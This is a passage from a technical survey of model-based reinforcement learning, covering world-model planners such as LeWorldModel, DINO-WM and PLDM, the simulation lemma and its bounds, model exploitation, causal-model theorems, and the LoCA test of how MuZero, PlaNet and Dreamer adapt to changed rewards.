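The success rate rose from 8% with 200 Push-T recordings to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500.

An agent can also collect its own training data. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, explored without rewards by seeking out situations where several versions of its dynamics model disagreed. When it later received a reward function, it trained a policy on experience simulated by its model. It could reuse the model for new tasks, but it still had to learn a policy for each one.

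LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is a much smaller model that learns its own encoder. Such training can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every picture the same latent state, which makes the predictor always right and the model useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term in the training formula, which pushes the latent states to spread out like a normal distribution. The encoder turns each picture into a single list of 192 numbers. On Push-T the model reached 96%, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, an earlier model that also learns its own encoder. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, and both older models did better on a simple two-room navigation task.

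These success rates are for nearby goals. Maes and colleagues took each test from a recording, with one moment as the start and the moment 25 actions later as the goal, and gave the agent 50 actions to reach it. Each goal was new to the planner, but the recordings contained a route to it.

### Policies that accept a goal

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives the goal as an extra input and learns to reach many goals, so, like a planner, it can pursue a new goal without retraining. This makes it a stronger baseline for a planner than the Atari agents in the earlier sections. In the *stable-worldmodel* comparison, a goal-conditioned policy that imitates recorded actions succeeded on 84% of the cube tasks. Planning succeeded on 72% with LeWorldModel and 86% with DINO-WM.

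*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough comparison. It tests PLDM, the paper's own model with a planner, against four goal-conditioned methods and HILP, a zero-shot reinforcement learning method, all trained on recordings without rewards. HILP learns a latent space in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any requested direction through that space. PLDM plans with a relative of the cross-entropy method that weights every action sequence by its cost instead of keeping only the best few. The cost is the sum of the distances to the goal at every predicted step, whereas DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use only the distance at the last step.

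One of the two environments has two rooms joined by a door, and the agent has to reach a point in the other room. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of models trained on 3 million steps of good recordings and models trained on 3 million steps in which the agent never went through the door.

| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100 | 100 |
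| HIQL (goal-conditioned) | 96 | 26 |
| GCIQL (goal-conditioned) | 94 | 22 |
| CRL (goal-conditioned) | 89 | 15 |
| GCBC (goal-conditioned imitation) | 86 | 8 |
| PLDM (planning) | 80 | 34 |

With plenty of good data and no change to the game, planning performed worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that good routes in the data teach a policy how to act but add little to a model that only learns how things move. When no recorded route passed through the door, the performance of PLDM, the planning method, dropped less than that of the goal-conditioned methods. HILP's performance did not drop at all, so a dynamics model is not the only way to combine separate pieces of experience.

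The ranking of the methods changes when the task or the layout does. One test of a new task reused the models trained on good recordings and added a second agent that chased the first through the rooms, so the first had to stay away from a given point instead of reaching it. For PLDM, reversing the sign of the cost made the planner look for action sequences that ended far from the chaser. For HILP, the direction given to the policy was reversed. The goal-conditioned policies couldn't take part because they accept only states to reach. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance.

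The test of new layouts used small mazes on a 4 × 4 grid with randomly placed walls. Each method trained on random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and then had to navigate mazes it hadn't seen. In a single fixed maze, every method succeeded 100% of the time. In the unseen mazes, PLDM did best and coped even after training on only five mazes, while the policies failed more often the more the test mazes differed from the training mazes.

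The design of PLDM's predictor probably helps here. In the mazes, the predictor consists of three small convolutional layers, which apply the same local calculation at every point of the map, so what it learns about hitting a wall in one place applies everywhere. This resembles the rules about kinds of objects in the previous section, although PLDM has no built-in definition of a wall. The tasks are simple navigation with a moving dot, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results carry over to physical robots.

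### Changed colours, sizes and shapes

The mazes looked alike apart from their walls. *stable-worldmodel*'s tests keep the same goal task and change one property of Push-T. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the sharp drop mentioned in the first section.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
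| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of the pusher | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The scores in the "None" row are far below the 94% and 92% that LeWorldModel and DINO-WM reached in the platform's ordinary Push-T test, so the scores in this table are comparable only with one another. DINO-WM's score hardly changes when the pusher or the block changes colour, which fits the earlier finding that pretrained features hold up better under changes in appearance. But its score starts at 20%, so it has little room to fall.

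Changing the background colour reduced LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%, even though the colour doesn't affect how the block slides. In a separate test by Maes and colleagues, the same kind of model's prediction error rose clearly when objects teleported, but only slightly, and not statistically significantly, when an object changed colour. A model can therefore plan much worse after a colour change even if its prediction error seems to depend little on colour.

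### Computation per move

A policy computes its action in one pass through a network, while a planner runs its model thousands of times each time it replans. In the two-room test, an episode of 200 moves took PLDM 13.44 seconds and the GCIQL policy 0.12 seconds, or about 67 and 0.6 milliseconds per move. An Atari agent that chooses an action every four frames has about 67 milliseconds per choice at the console's normal speed, so even this small model in a very simple environment would only just run in real time.

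Planning with larger models takes far longer. Zhou and colleagues report 53 seconds for a single DINO-WM plan with 100 sequences and ten rounds. That delay is acceptable in a simulator that waits for the agent, but not in a game that keeps running. Most of the computation goes into predicting 196 patches for each picture. LeWorldModel predicts only one list of numbers per picture, plans up to 48 times faster and finishes a plan in under a second. When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel clearly did better on Push-T and the cube task.

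Another way to save time is to let a policy suggest the actions. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to predict the next latent state and to propose actions. The model can act directly as a policy, or use its own predictions to choose among the actions it samples. This wastes fewer guesses and keeps the proposals close to actions covered by the training data. However, if a goal calls for unusual behaviour, the policy may never propose the right action.

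### Goals beyond the planning window

The puck planner works because every guess gets a different score. Suppose instead that the goal is at position 20 and the agent earns 1 point for coming within 0.1 of it and nothing otherwise. All six sequences score zero, as every sequence did for the corridor planner that looked only two moves ahead. The planner chooses its top two arbitrarily, so the centre moves at random.

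Scoring by distance avoids this, since a sequence that ends at 2.6 scores better than one that ends at 0.2 even if the goal is at 20. But distance can favor the wrong plan. If the goal is just behind a wall and the door is far off to the side, a short plan that presses against the wall scores better than one that heads for the door. The proof in *Aim Short to Reach Far* concerns this kind of problem. A value function would help by estimating the reward beyond the end of the plan, but a stored one was learned for the old goal.

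Planning further ahead is the obvious remedy, but it takes more computation. Each added step gives the planner more action values to search over, and Maes and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy method struggles when there are many. Prediction errors also build up along a rollout. Maes and colleagues name short horizons as a main limitation of their model and suggest planning at several levels, with coarse steps at the higher levels and fine steps at the lower ones.

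In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried planning toward new goals with a jumpy model, which predicts the state ten steps ahead in one go. Their system learned from recordings of a simulated robot arm carrying out two simple behaviours per episode, such as opening the gripper or lifting the red object. It learned to compress each ten-step stretch into a short code that represents a skill. One network turns a code back into actions, and the jumpy model predicts the state that the skill will lead to. The planner samples 1,000 sequences of three codes, so it needs only three predictions to look 30 steps ahead in each sequence. It scores the sequences with a written reward function and follows the start of the best one. It samples only once and doesn't use the scores to refine its guesses.

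They compared this with planning over single actions using a one-step model. The table shows the average total reward over episodes of up to 400 steps.

| Task | In the recordings? | Jumpy model | One-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold red object above blue | Yes | 279 | 73 |
| Hold red object above green | No | 266 | 85 |
| Stack red object on green | No | 163 | 46 |
| Reach for green object | No | 241 | 376 |
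| Lift green object | No | 60 | 115 |

The jumpy model did much better than the one-step model on tasks with several stages, but the one-step model was ahead on reaching for an object, which needs little foresight. The jumpy model held the red object above the green one almost as well as above the blue one, though the recordings showed only red above blue. The agent relies on a learned policy to turn codes into actions, so it reuses old skills as well as the old model.

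Neither planner could lift the green object properly, although the jumpy planner scored 308 for lifting the red one. The gripper never held anything green in the recordings, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the jumpy model's rollouts hardly ever reached a state in which it did.

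## How model errors turn into bad plans

The jumpy planner's trouble with the green object suggests that a model can be accurate wherever it has data and still produce a bad plan. Good planning depends on how wrong the model is about the plans the planner considers, and on how far those errors spread. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the harm that errors of a given size can do.

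### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares the real game with a learned model that has the same states, actions and discount γ. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Two numbers describe the model's errors:

- ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, over all states and actions.
- ε_P is the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities. For one state and action, the L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of every next state. If two outcomes have real probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.895 and 0.105, the L1 error is 0.01.

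For any fixed policy, the value in the model and the value in the real game then differ by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × R_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the lemma in this form. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) has the same constant of ½ for rewards between 0 and 1.

The proof splits the gap between the real value V and the model's value V̂ into three parts. If P and R are the real probabilities and rewards under the policy, and P̂ and R̂ are the model's, then

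V(s) − V̂(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) × V(s′) + γ Σ P̂ × (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).

- The reward part is at most ε_R.
- In the middle part, every value V(s′) lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). P and P̂ each add up to 1, so subtracting the same number from every V(s′) doesn't change the sum. After subtracting the midpoint, no value is further from zero than R_max/(2(1 − γ)), so this part is at most γ × ε_P × R_max/(2(1 − γ)). The ½ comes from this step.
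- The last part is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest gap in any state.

So Δ is at most ε_R + γ × ε_P × R_max/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ. Solving for Δ gives the lemma.

The table below assumes R_max = 1, perfect reward predictions and ε_P = 0.01. The last column shows a sharper bound that Lobel and Parr proved.

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
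| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |

A model that does almost no harm to plans at γ = 0.9 can ruin them at γ = 0.99. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, and the effect of transition errors grows with the square of that number, while the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to it.

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, but a planner uses the model to choose its policy. The model's estimate may be too high for the plan the planner picks and too low for the best plan, so the loss can be twice the bound. At γ = 0.99, twice the bound is 99 points out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

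### Why the bound is a worst case

Lobel and Parr found that the lemma is loose because its last step lets the model misplace the same probability more than once. They instead tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of its value at each move. With ε_P = 0.01, at least 60% of the overlap is left after 100 moves.

They also constructed a case that reaches the sharper bound exactly. The real game gives 1 point per step forever. The model predicts the same, except for a 0.5% chance per step of entering a state that never gives points again. At γ = 0.99, the real value is 100 and the predicted value is 66.9.

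In this case the model makes its error at every step, and each error loses the agent points. Most errors in a game are less harmful, because many of them don't affect the choice between plans. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared two world models whose prediction errors differed by a factor of 8.15, and found no statistical difference in how well the agent planned. The *stable-worldmodel* tests also found a poor correlation between prediction error and planning success.

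The bound can also be useless for a model that is nearly right. In a deterministic game, a model that predicts a single next state has an L1 error of 0 if the prediction is exactly right and 2 if it is wrong, even if the predicted state is close to the true one. One wrong prediction anywhere makes ε_P equal to 2, and at γ = 0.9 the lemma then gives an error bound of 90 points on a scale with a maximum of 10.

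### How errors grow over a rollout

For such models, distance is a better measure. Suppose the model of the sliding puck adds 0.01 too much speed at each step. The speed error accumulates, so the predicted position is off by 0.01 after one step, 0.55 after ten, and 3.25 after 25, which is more than the distance to the goal in the earlier example.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for distances. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one move can stretch the difference between two nearly identical situations, and let L_π be the same factor for the policy's choice of action. Each step then multiplies an existing error by at most L_f(1 + L_π), and the model adds a new error. The proof requires γ × L_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1. With L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.1, the product is 0.99 at γ = 0.9, but 1.089 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee no longer applies. Collisions break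 the condition altogether, because a ball that just clips the edge of the paddle and a ball that just misses it start out almost together and then move in opposite directions.

A short planning window limits the damage. Lobel and Parr give the lemma for a plan of H steps without a discount:

ε_R × H + ε_P × H(H − 1)/4.

With ε_P = 0.01 and no reward error, the limit is 0.05 out of 5 points for a five-step plan, 1.5 out of 25 for a 25-step plan, and 24.75 out of 100 for a 100-step plan.

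Replanning helps because every new rollout starts from the real state. If the puck's planner replans after five moves, it has to correct an error of 0.15 instead of 3.25. But replanning doesn't change the model, so with reversed keys each new plan repeats the same mistake. The formula also covers only rewards inside the window. Shortening the plan reduces the harm from model errors but increases the harm from ignoring later rewards, as when the last bricks were beyond the Breakout planner's window.

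An agent can fail because of its search as well as its model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) splits an agent's failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach using only the model's scores, within the same computing budget. Nobody can observe that minimum directly, but the failure rate of any planner that meets these conditions is an upper limit on it. If the original planner fails in 50 of 100 attempts and another planner fails in 20 with the same model and budget, the model accounts for at most 20 failures and the search for at least 30. By this definition, a misleading distance score counts as model error even if every predicted state is correct.

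### Coverage

ε_P is a maximum over every state and action, including those the agent never tried, so testing a model on recorded play can't measure it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second simulation lemma that uses the model's average error on the recorded data instead. The price is an extra term, which grows with the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data.

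A game variant can make that extra term very large. If the prize in the corridor moves to cell 1, the new best policy takes a different action from the old one in every cell. Even a tiny average error on the old data may then give no indication of how good the new plan is.

One remedy is to explore without any goal before the goal is known. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much play is enough. Their agent first explores a game with S states, A actions and H moves per episode, and receives no rewards. Afterwards somebody names a reward function, and the agent has to find a policy within ε of the best one without playing again. Their method has four steps:

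1. For each state and each time step, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and run an existing learning algorithm on it. Keep the policies it finds.
2. Play many more episodes, choosing one of these policies at random each time.
3. Fill in the table of counts from those episodes.
4. When the real reward function arrives, plan with the table.

About H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. The same data work for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results of the last. Jin and colleagues also proved that in the worst case every method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. Learning for a single known reward takes about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every possible goal adds a factor of S to the number of episodes needed.

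*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews later algorithms whose data requirements depend less on episode length but are still proportional to S²A. In the corridor, S² is 196 with one moving ball and about 7.5 million with three. The guarantee applies to a table with a separate entry for each state. An agent that learns one rule for all balls needs much less data if the rule is right.

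The result covers goal changes but not layout changes. The method ignores states that every policy has at most a tiny probability of reaching, because they can't add much to expected reward, whatever the goal. That reasoning holds only if the layout stays the same. If a room was always locked during exploration and the variant starts the player inside it, the agent has no data about that room.

### Model exploitation

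A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. The planner is therefore more likely to choose an overrated plan than if it chose at random. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's scores for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan with the highest score will appear about 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten plans, the difference is about 1.5 points, so searching more plans makes the problem worse.

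Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as one policy having a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. The simulation lemma shows that if the model's value for every policy is within 0.45 of the real value, the model can't reverse the order of two policies whose real values differ by more than 0.9.

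In the best-known case, described in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the shooting game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to survive for as long as possible. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

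In Ha and Schmidhuber's model, a setting called the temperature controls how random the predictions are. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table shows the average number of steps survived, with the spread. An episode ends after 2,100 steps, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

| Temperature | Inside the model | Real game |
|---|---|---|
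| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the model was almost deterministic and never simulated a monster firing. The policy got a nearly perfect score in the simulated game but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210 steps. More randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

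This policy was trained only in imagination, never in the real game. A planner that acts in the real game observes after each move that the fireball is still there. But if its model stays frozen, it can keep choosing moves that the model wrongly predicts will remove the fireball.

Large models still have the problem that small networks had in 2018. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot's policy with a search inside a large video model. In its example from a block-stacking game, the model might predict that a block stays upright when it should topple, and the search would then label a bad move as a success. The robot succeeded in pulling blocks from the tower 64.7% of the time with a frozen model and 69.3% with one that the researchers kept updating on its real attempts. That is a difference of seven over 150 attempts, which could be chance, but the average number of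 blocks removed in a row also rose, from 1.90 to 2.60.

### Ensembles and penalties

A common defence is to train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as a warning. This group is called an ensemble. Its members tend to agree where they have data and to differ where they have to guess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives code for a planner that scores each step as

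predicted reward − c × (variance of the models' predicted next states),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. In a made-up example, three models predict how far a push will move the puck, and the reward is the distance. For a familiar push they predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. For an unfamiliar one they predict 4, 9 and 5. Judged by the averages, the unfamiliar push looks better, at 6 against 5. Its predictions have a variance of 7, though, compared with 0.01 for the familiar push. With c = 1 the scores become −1 and 4.99, and the planner picks the familiar push.

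Other methods keep imagined rollouts short and start them from real states, or treat uncertain transitions as dead ends. A planner can also draw its guesses from actions like those in the recordings. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which plans over learned skills (short stretches of actions), gives a reason why this helps. It proves that the model's average error on the first skills the planner samples is at most its error on the training skills plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the distributions of sampled and training skills. The proof covers only one prediction step and the planner's first guesses, and later rounds of search can move away from those guesses.

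These defences keep the agent close to the states covered by the old recordings, but a game variant often requires it to go beyond them. If the prize has moved to the left end of the corridor, a strong penalty on uncertainty might keep the agent on the right. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes the same trade-off. Staying where the model is reliable gives up any improvement beyond that region, but a car that explores to widen the region will fail on the road. The paper proposes staging the failures offline, having an expert annotate them, and repeatedly refitting the model on the states that the planner reaches.

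Disagreement within an ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its models share. If every model learned the same misleading pattern from the same data, their predictions will agree and still be wrong.

### Causes and correlates

Suppose a door opens whenever the player steps on a switch, and a lamp lights up just before the door moves. Two models fit the recordings perfectly. One has learned that the switch opens the door, and the other that the door opens after the lamp lights. If a variant removes the lamp, the second model predicts that the door will stay shut. Its L1 error, which was 0 throughout training, is now 2 at the door, and its planner won't choose a plan that relies on the switch to open it.

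The agent needs data in which the lamp or the switch occurs without the other. More recordings of the same game wouldn't help, because the two always occur together there. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle made this mistake in its policy, and the half-negative-bricks test checked for the corresponding mistake about rewards.

A model can avoid the mistake if it is given a correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without one. When the models could observe everything, the graph did not directly affect their errors on unfamiliar data. But it limited the spread of errors when part of the state was hidden, and it helped when the layout changed. Learning the graph from raw sensor readings was much harder, and the paper calls it practically intractable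 when the agent can try only a few interventions.

### The causal-model theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent can't cope with every change of a certain kind unless it has learned what causes what. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, and the decision doesn't change any of the environment variables that affect its payoff.
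- The best decision depends on the environment, so that at least some changes to it call for a different choice.
- The changes are local interventions. Each one rewrites a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing an object's position or shifting it by five pixels. Random mixtures of these changes count too.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and chooses optimally under every one of them.

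Each variable in the environment must also have finitely many possible values, and the environment's description must include all common causes. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

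The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. In an example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for guessing whether a target is on the left or the right. When a flag is down, the target appears on the left with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number asks the agent which side it would guess if someone lowered the flag with probability q and otherwise placed the target on the right, and repeats the question for different values of q. Guessing left wins with probability 0.7q, and guessing right wins with probability 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so the agent switches from right to left there, and the observer can calculate the unknown probability as 1 ÷ (2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

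Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change and for any payoff. For small model errors, the loss grows in proportion to their size.

The 2024 theorem doesn't apply directly to a game, because a player's moves change what happens next. Richens and Everitt say it doesn't cover Markov decision processes, though they expected an extension to be possible. In the workshop paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) then proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, and showed how to apply it to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. For the reconstruction, the observer must already know all the variables, the exact payoff function and the immediate effects of the agent's decision, which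 in a game include what the buttons do.

The theorem implies that a game-playing agent that relies on a correlate must fail under some change in this family, even if it has passed every test so far. The theorem doesn't identify that change, and a few hundred altered Atari games are a small sample of all possible mixtures. It also doesn't show that an agent needs a separate dynamics model and a planner, since a policy could encode the causal knowledge, or that training will produce such knowledge. If the switch can't be distinguished from the lamp in the recordings, no learning method can reliably pick the right one from them.

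A later theorem concerns goals instead of changes to the environment, and it does allow actions to change the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible. Anyone who can query its policy can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

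√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that plays optimally on goals up to 51 steps deep, the error is at most 0.1. The policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem supports the idea that an agent must know the dynamics to pursue goals flexibly, whether or not it stores that knowledge in a separate model. It has little bearing on an Atari agent that learned to maximise a single score, because such an agent doesn't accept other goals. It also assumes that the game's rules stay the same and that the player can get from any state to any other. Breakout doesn't meet the second condition within a single game, because a destroyed brick doesn't come back until the whole wall does.

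## Why many model-based agents do not adapt

Most of the best-known model-based agents learn a policy or value function alongside the dynamics model. Training fits that policy or value function to the old goal, so an agent can keep playing for that goal after the game changes, even though it has a dynamics model. PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero, which appeared between 2018 and 2020, cover the main designs.

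PlaNet has no policy. It searches for a good action sequence with the cross-entropy method, scoring the candidates with a reward predictor, and replans as it plays.

Dreamer trains a policy in imagination, in a loop:

1. Play the real game with the current policy and store what happens.
2. Update the world model on the stored experience.
3. Let the policy act inside the model, starting from stored situations.
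4. Adjust the policy so that it earns more predicted reward, and return to step 1.

In the real game the policy picks each move and the agent doesn't search at all.

MuZero searches a tree of possible moves inside its model while it plays. But a learned policy steers the search towards some moves, and a learned value function scores the positions where the search stops.

| Agent | How it picks a move | Parts that reflect the old goal |
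|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Search in the model | Reward predictor |
| Dreamer | Policy | Reward predictor, value function, policy |
| MuZero | Search in the model, guided by a policy and a value function | Reward predictor, value function, policy, and the model's latent state |

After a goal change, PlaNet should need only a corrected reward predictor. Dreamer would also have to train its policy in imagination again, which takes computation but no further play if its model is good. MuZero is harder to adapt because its model learns only from rewards, values and the policy.

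### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, proposed a test of whether an agent really uses its model to adapt. They took the idea from neuroscience experiments that separate habit from planning in people and animals. Wan and colleagues simplified the test in 2022, and theirs is the version with two exits from the first section.

The exits lie far apart, and moves that don't reach an exit earn nothing. A zone surrounds the first exit, and an agent can leave this zone only by ending the game. Training has two phases.

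- In phase 1, the first exit pays 4 and the second pays 2. The agent starts each game from a random place and trains until it plays well.
- In phase 2, the first exit pays 1 and the second still pays 2. Every training game now starts inside the trap zone, so the agent sees the new payment and nothing else.

The experimenters regularly pause learning and test the agent from starting points all over the game. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible score in both phases. Nobody tells the agent that the reward has changed. The 2020 version measured performance only in a third phase, in which the agent could again train everywhere.

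Take a state that is 3 steps from the first exit and 6 from the second, with γ = 0.9.

| | First exit | Second exit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18 | First |
| After the change | 1 × 0.9² = 0.81 | 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18 | Second |

The best exit changes in every state outside the trap zone where the two distances differ by six steps or fewer. An agent therefore has to correct one number and use it to update its behavior in states it hasn't visited since phase 1. A model-free agent can't do this because it learns only from the states it visits.

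The agent has to learn the new reward by playing, so the test doesn't measure zero-shot transfer. The agent could skip that step if a person wrote the new reward into a planner's reward function.

### Three small agents, one of which adapts

Wan and colleagues first ran the test on a small grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. Their three model-based agents all kept a table of state values V and improved it by recomputing one entry per time step. With a one-step model the update is

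V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ],

where r and P are the learned rewards and transition probabilities.

| What the model predicts | Which entry the agent recomputes | Adapts in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

All three did about equally well in phase 1, so the difference did not show in their scores on the original game. In phase 2, the two that failed did even worse than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. Sarsa(λ) kept heading for the first exit and collected the 1 point, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

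The agent that recomputes only the current state shows the first of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues identified, in which an agent relies on a value function but updates it only at its current state. In the worked example, the trap zone covers the states one and two steps from the first exit. The table shows the value function along the path after a long phase 2.

| Steps from the first exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
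|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 1 | 0.9 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

Only the first two entries have changed. Three steps from the exit, the agent compares 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for moving closer with 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.62 for moving away, so it moves away. Four steps from the exit, it compares 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 for moving closer with 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.36 for moving away, so it moves closer again. It alternates between these two positions until the test game ends, even though its one-step model is correct throughout.

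The second failure mode is a policy-dependent model, which made going left in the corridor look pointless. Three steps from the first exit, the two-step model predicts that moving away leads back to the same state, because the agent always turned round in phase 1. No action seems to bring the second exit closer, so the calculation never includes its value of 1.18. Phase 2 can't correct this because the agent gets no new data outside the trap zone.

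Van Seijen and colleagues found that predicting several steps ahead under the current policy helps an agent learn one task but hurts it when the task changes. They measured regret, which adds up the training steps during which the agent fails its test games, so a regret of 2,000 is equivalent to failing every game for 2,000 steps and none afterwards. When they trained agents directly on the new task, with no earlier phases, a five-step model had a lower regret than a one-step model (34,510 against 42,980). After the two phases of the adaptation test, the ranking reversed, with a regret of 1,680 for the one-step model, 24,870 for the two-step model and 34,770 for the five-step model.

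### MuZero on Mountain Car

In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues ran the test on MuZero with a version of Mountain Car. In this classic task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They made the hilltop the first exit and added a second, which the car reaches by coming almost to rest in the valley.

MuZero's best regret was 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal model-based agent. It carried over some of what it had learned, but it still needed extra training throughout the game before it reliably went to the better exit. Doubling the simulated moves per decision from 50 to 100 made no substantial difference. The amount of random exploration at the start of each search mattered more. Raising that setting from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the regret from 5,930 to 2,240, but at 0.4 the regret rose to 4,350. At 0.6 and above, the agent never settled on the right exit.

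Wan and colleagues attribute the result partly to the first failure mode. MuZero stores its experience in a replay buffer, a store of past play from which it draws training examples. Next to each recorded situation it keeps the value that its search computed at the time. It later trains the value function towards

the rewards of the next n steps + γⁿ × the stored value n steps later.

In phase 2, the stored values outside the trap zone still date from phase 1, so each round of training trains the value function on the old goal again. MuZero's reanalyse option re-runs the search on old recordings with the latest network, which should in principle reduce the problem.

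PlaNet couldn't solve this Mountain Car task, probably because the exits were 80 to 120 steps away. It would otherwise have been an informative comparison, because it has no value function that could become outdated.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a robot arm

Two years later Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, but not MuZero, on a task called Reacher. The agent sees 64 × 64 pixel images of a two-jointed arm and has to hold the arm's tip on a target. The modified task had two targets in opposite corners, one inside a trap zone.

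Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted. PlaNet's failure is more surprising because PlaNet has no policy or value function. The problem was the reward predictor its planner used.

The third failure mode is interference from old data. The agents drew training examples at random from a large replay buffer, which in phase 2 still held many records of the first target giving a reward of 4. The reward predictor therefore settled between the old reward and the new one. In a later run of the same test with DreamerV2, the predicted reward ended up at about 2.5 instead of 1.

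An error of that size ruins the plan in the worked example. With a predicted reward of 2.5, the first exit seems to be worth 2.5 × 0.81 = 2.03, well above 1.18. The choice changes only when the predicted reward falls below about 1.46. If the predictor averages the payments in its data, this happens only when fewer than about 15% of the records of this exit are old.

Emptying the buffer at the start of phase 2 leads to the fourth failure mode, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network trained only on new examples tends to forget what it learned from earlier ones. When DreamerV2 trained only on new data from the trap zone, it predicted the first target's reward correctly, but its predictions everywhere else were completely wrong. The experimenters had already helped the agent by clearing the buffer at the right moment, which it couldn't have done itself.

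Old data also kept hurting adaptation over the long run. When DreamerV2 kept its full replay buffer and could train everywhere again, it stayed with the worse target even after much longer training.

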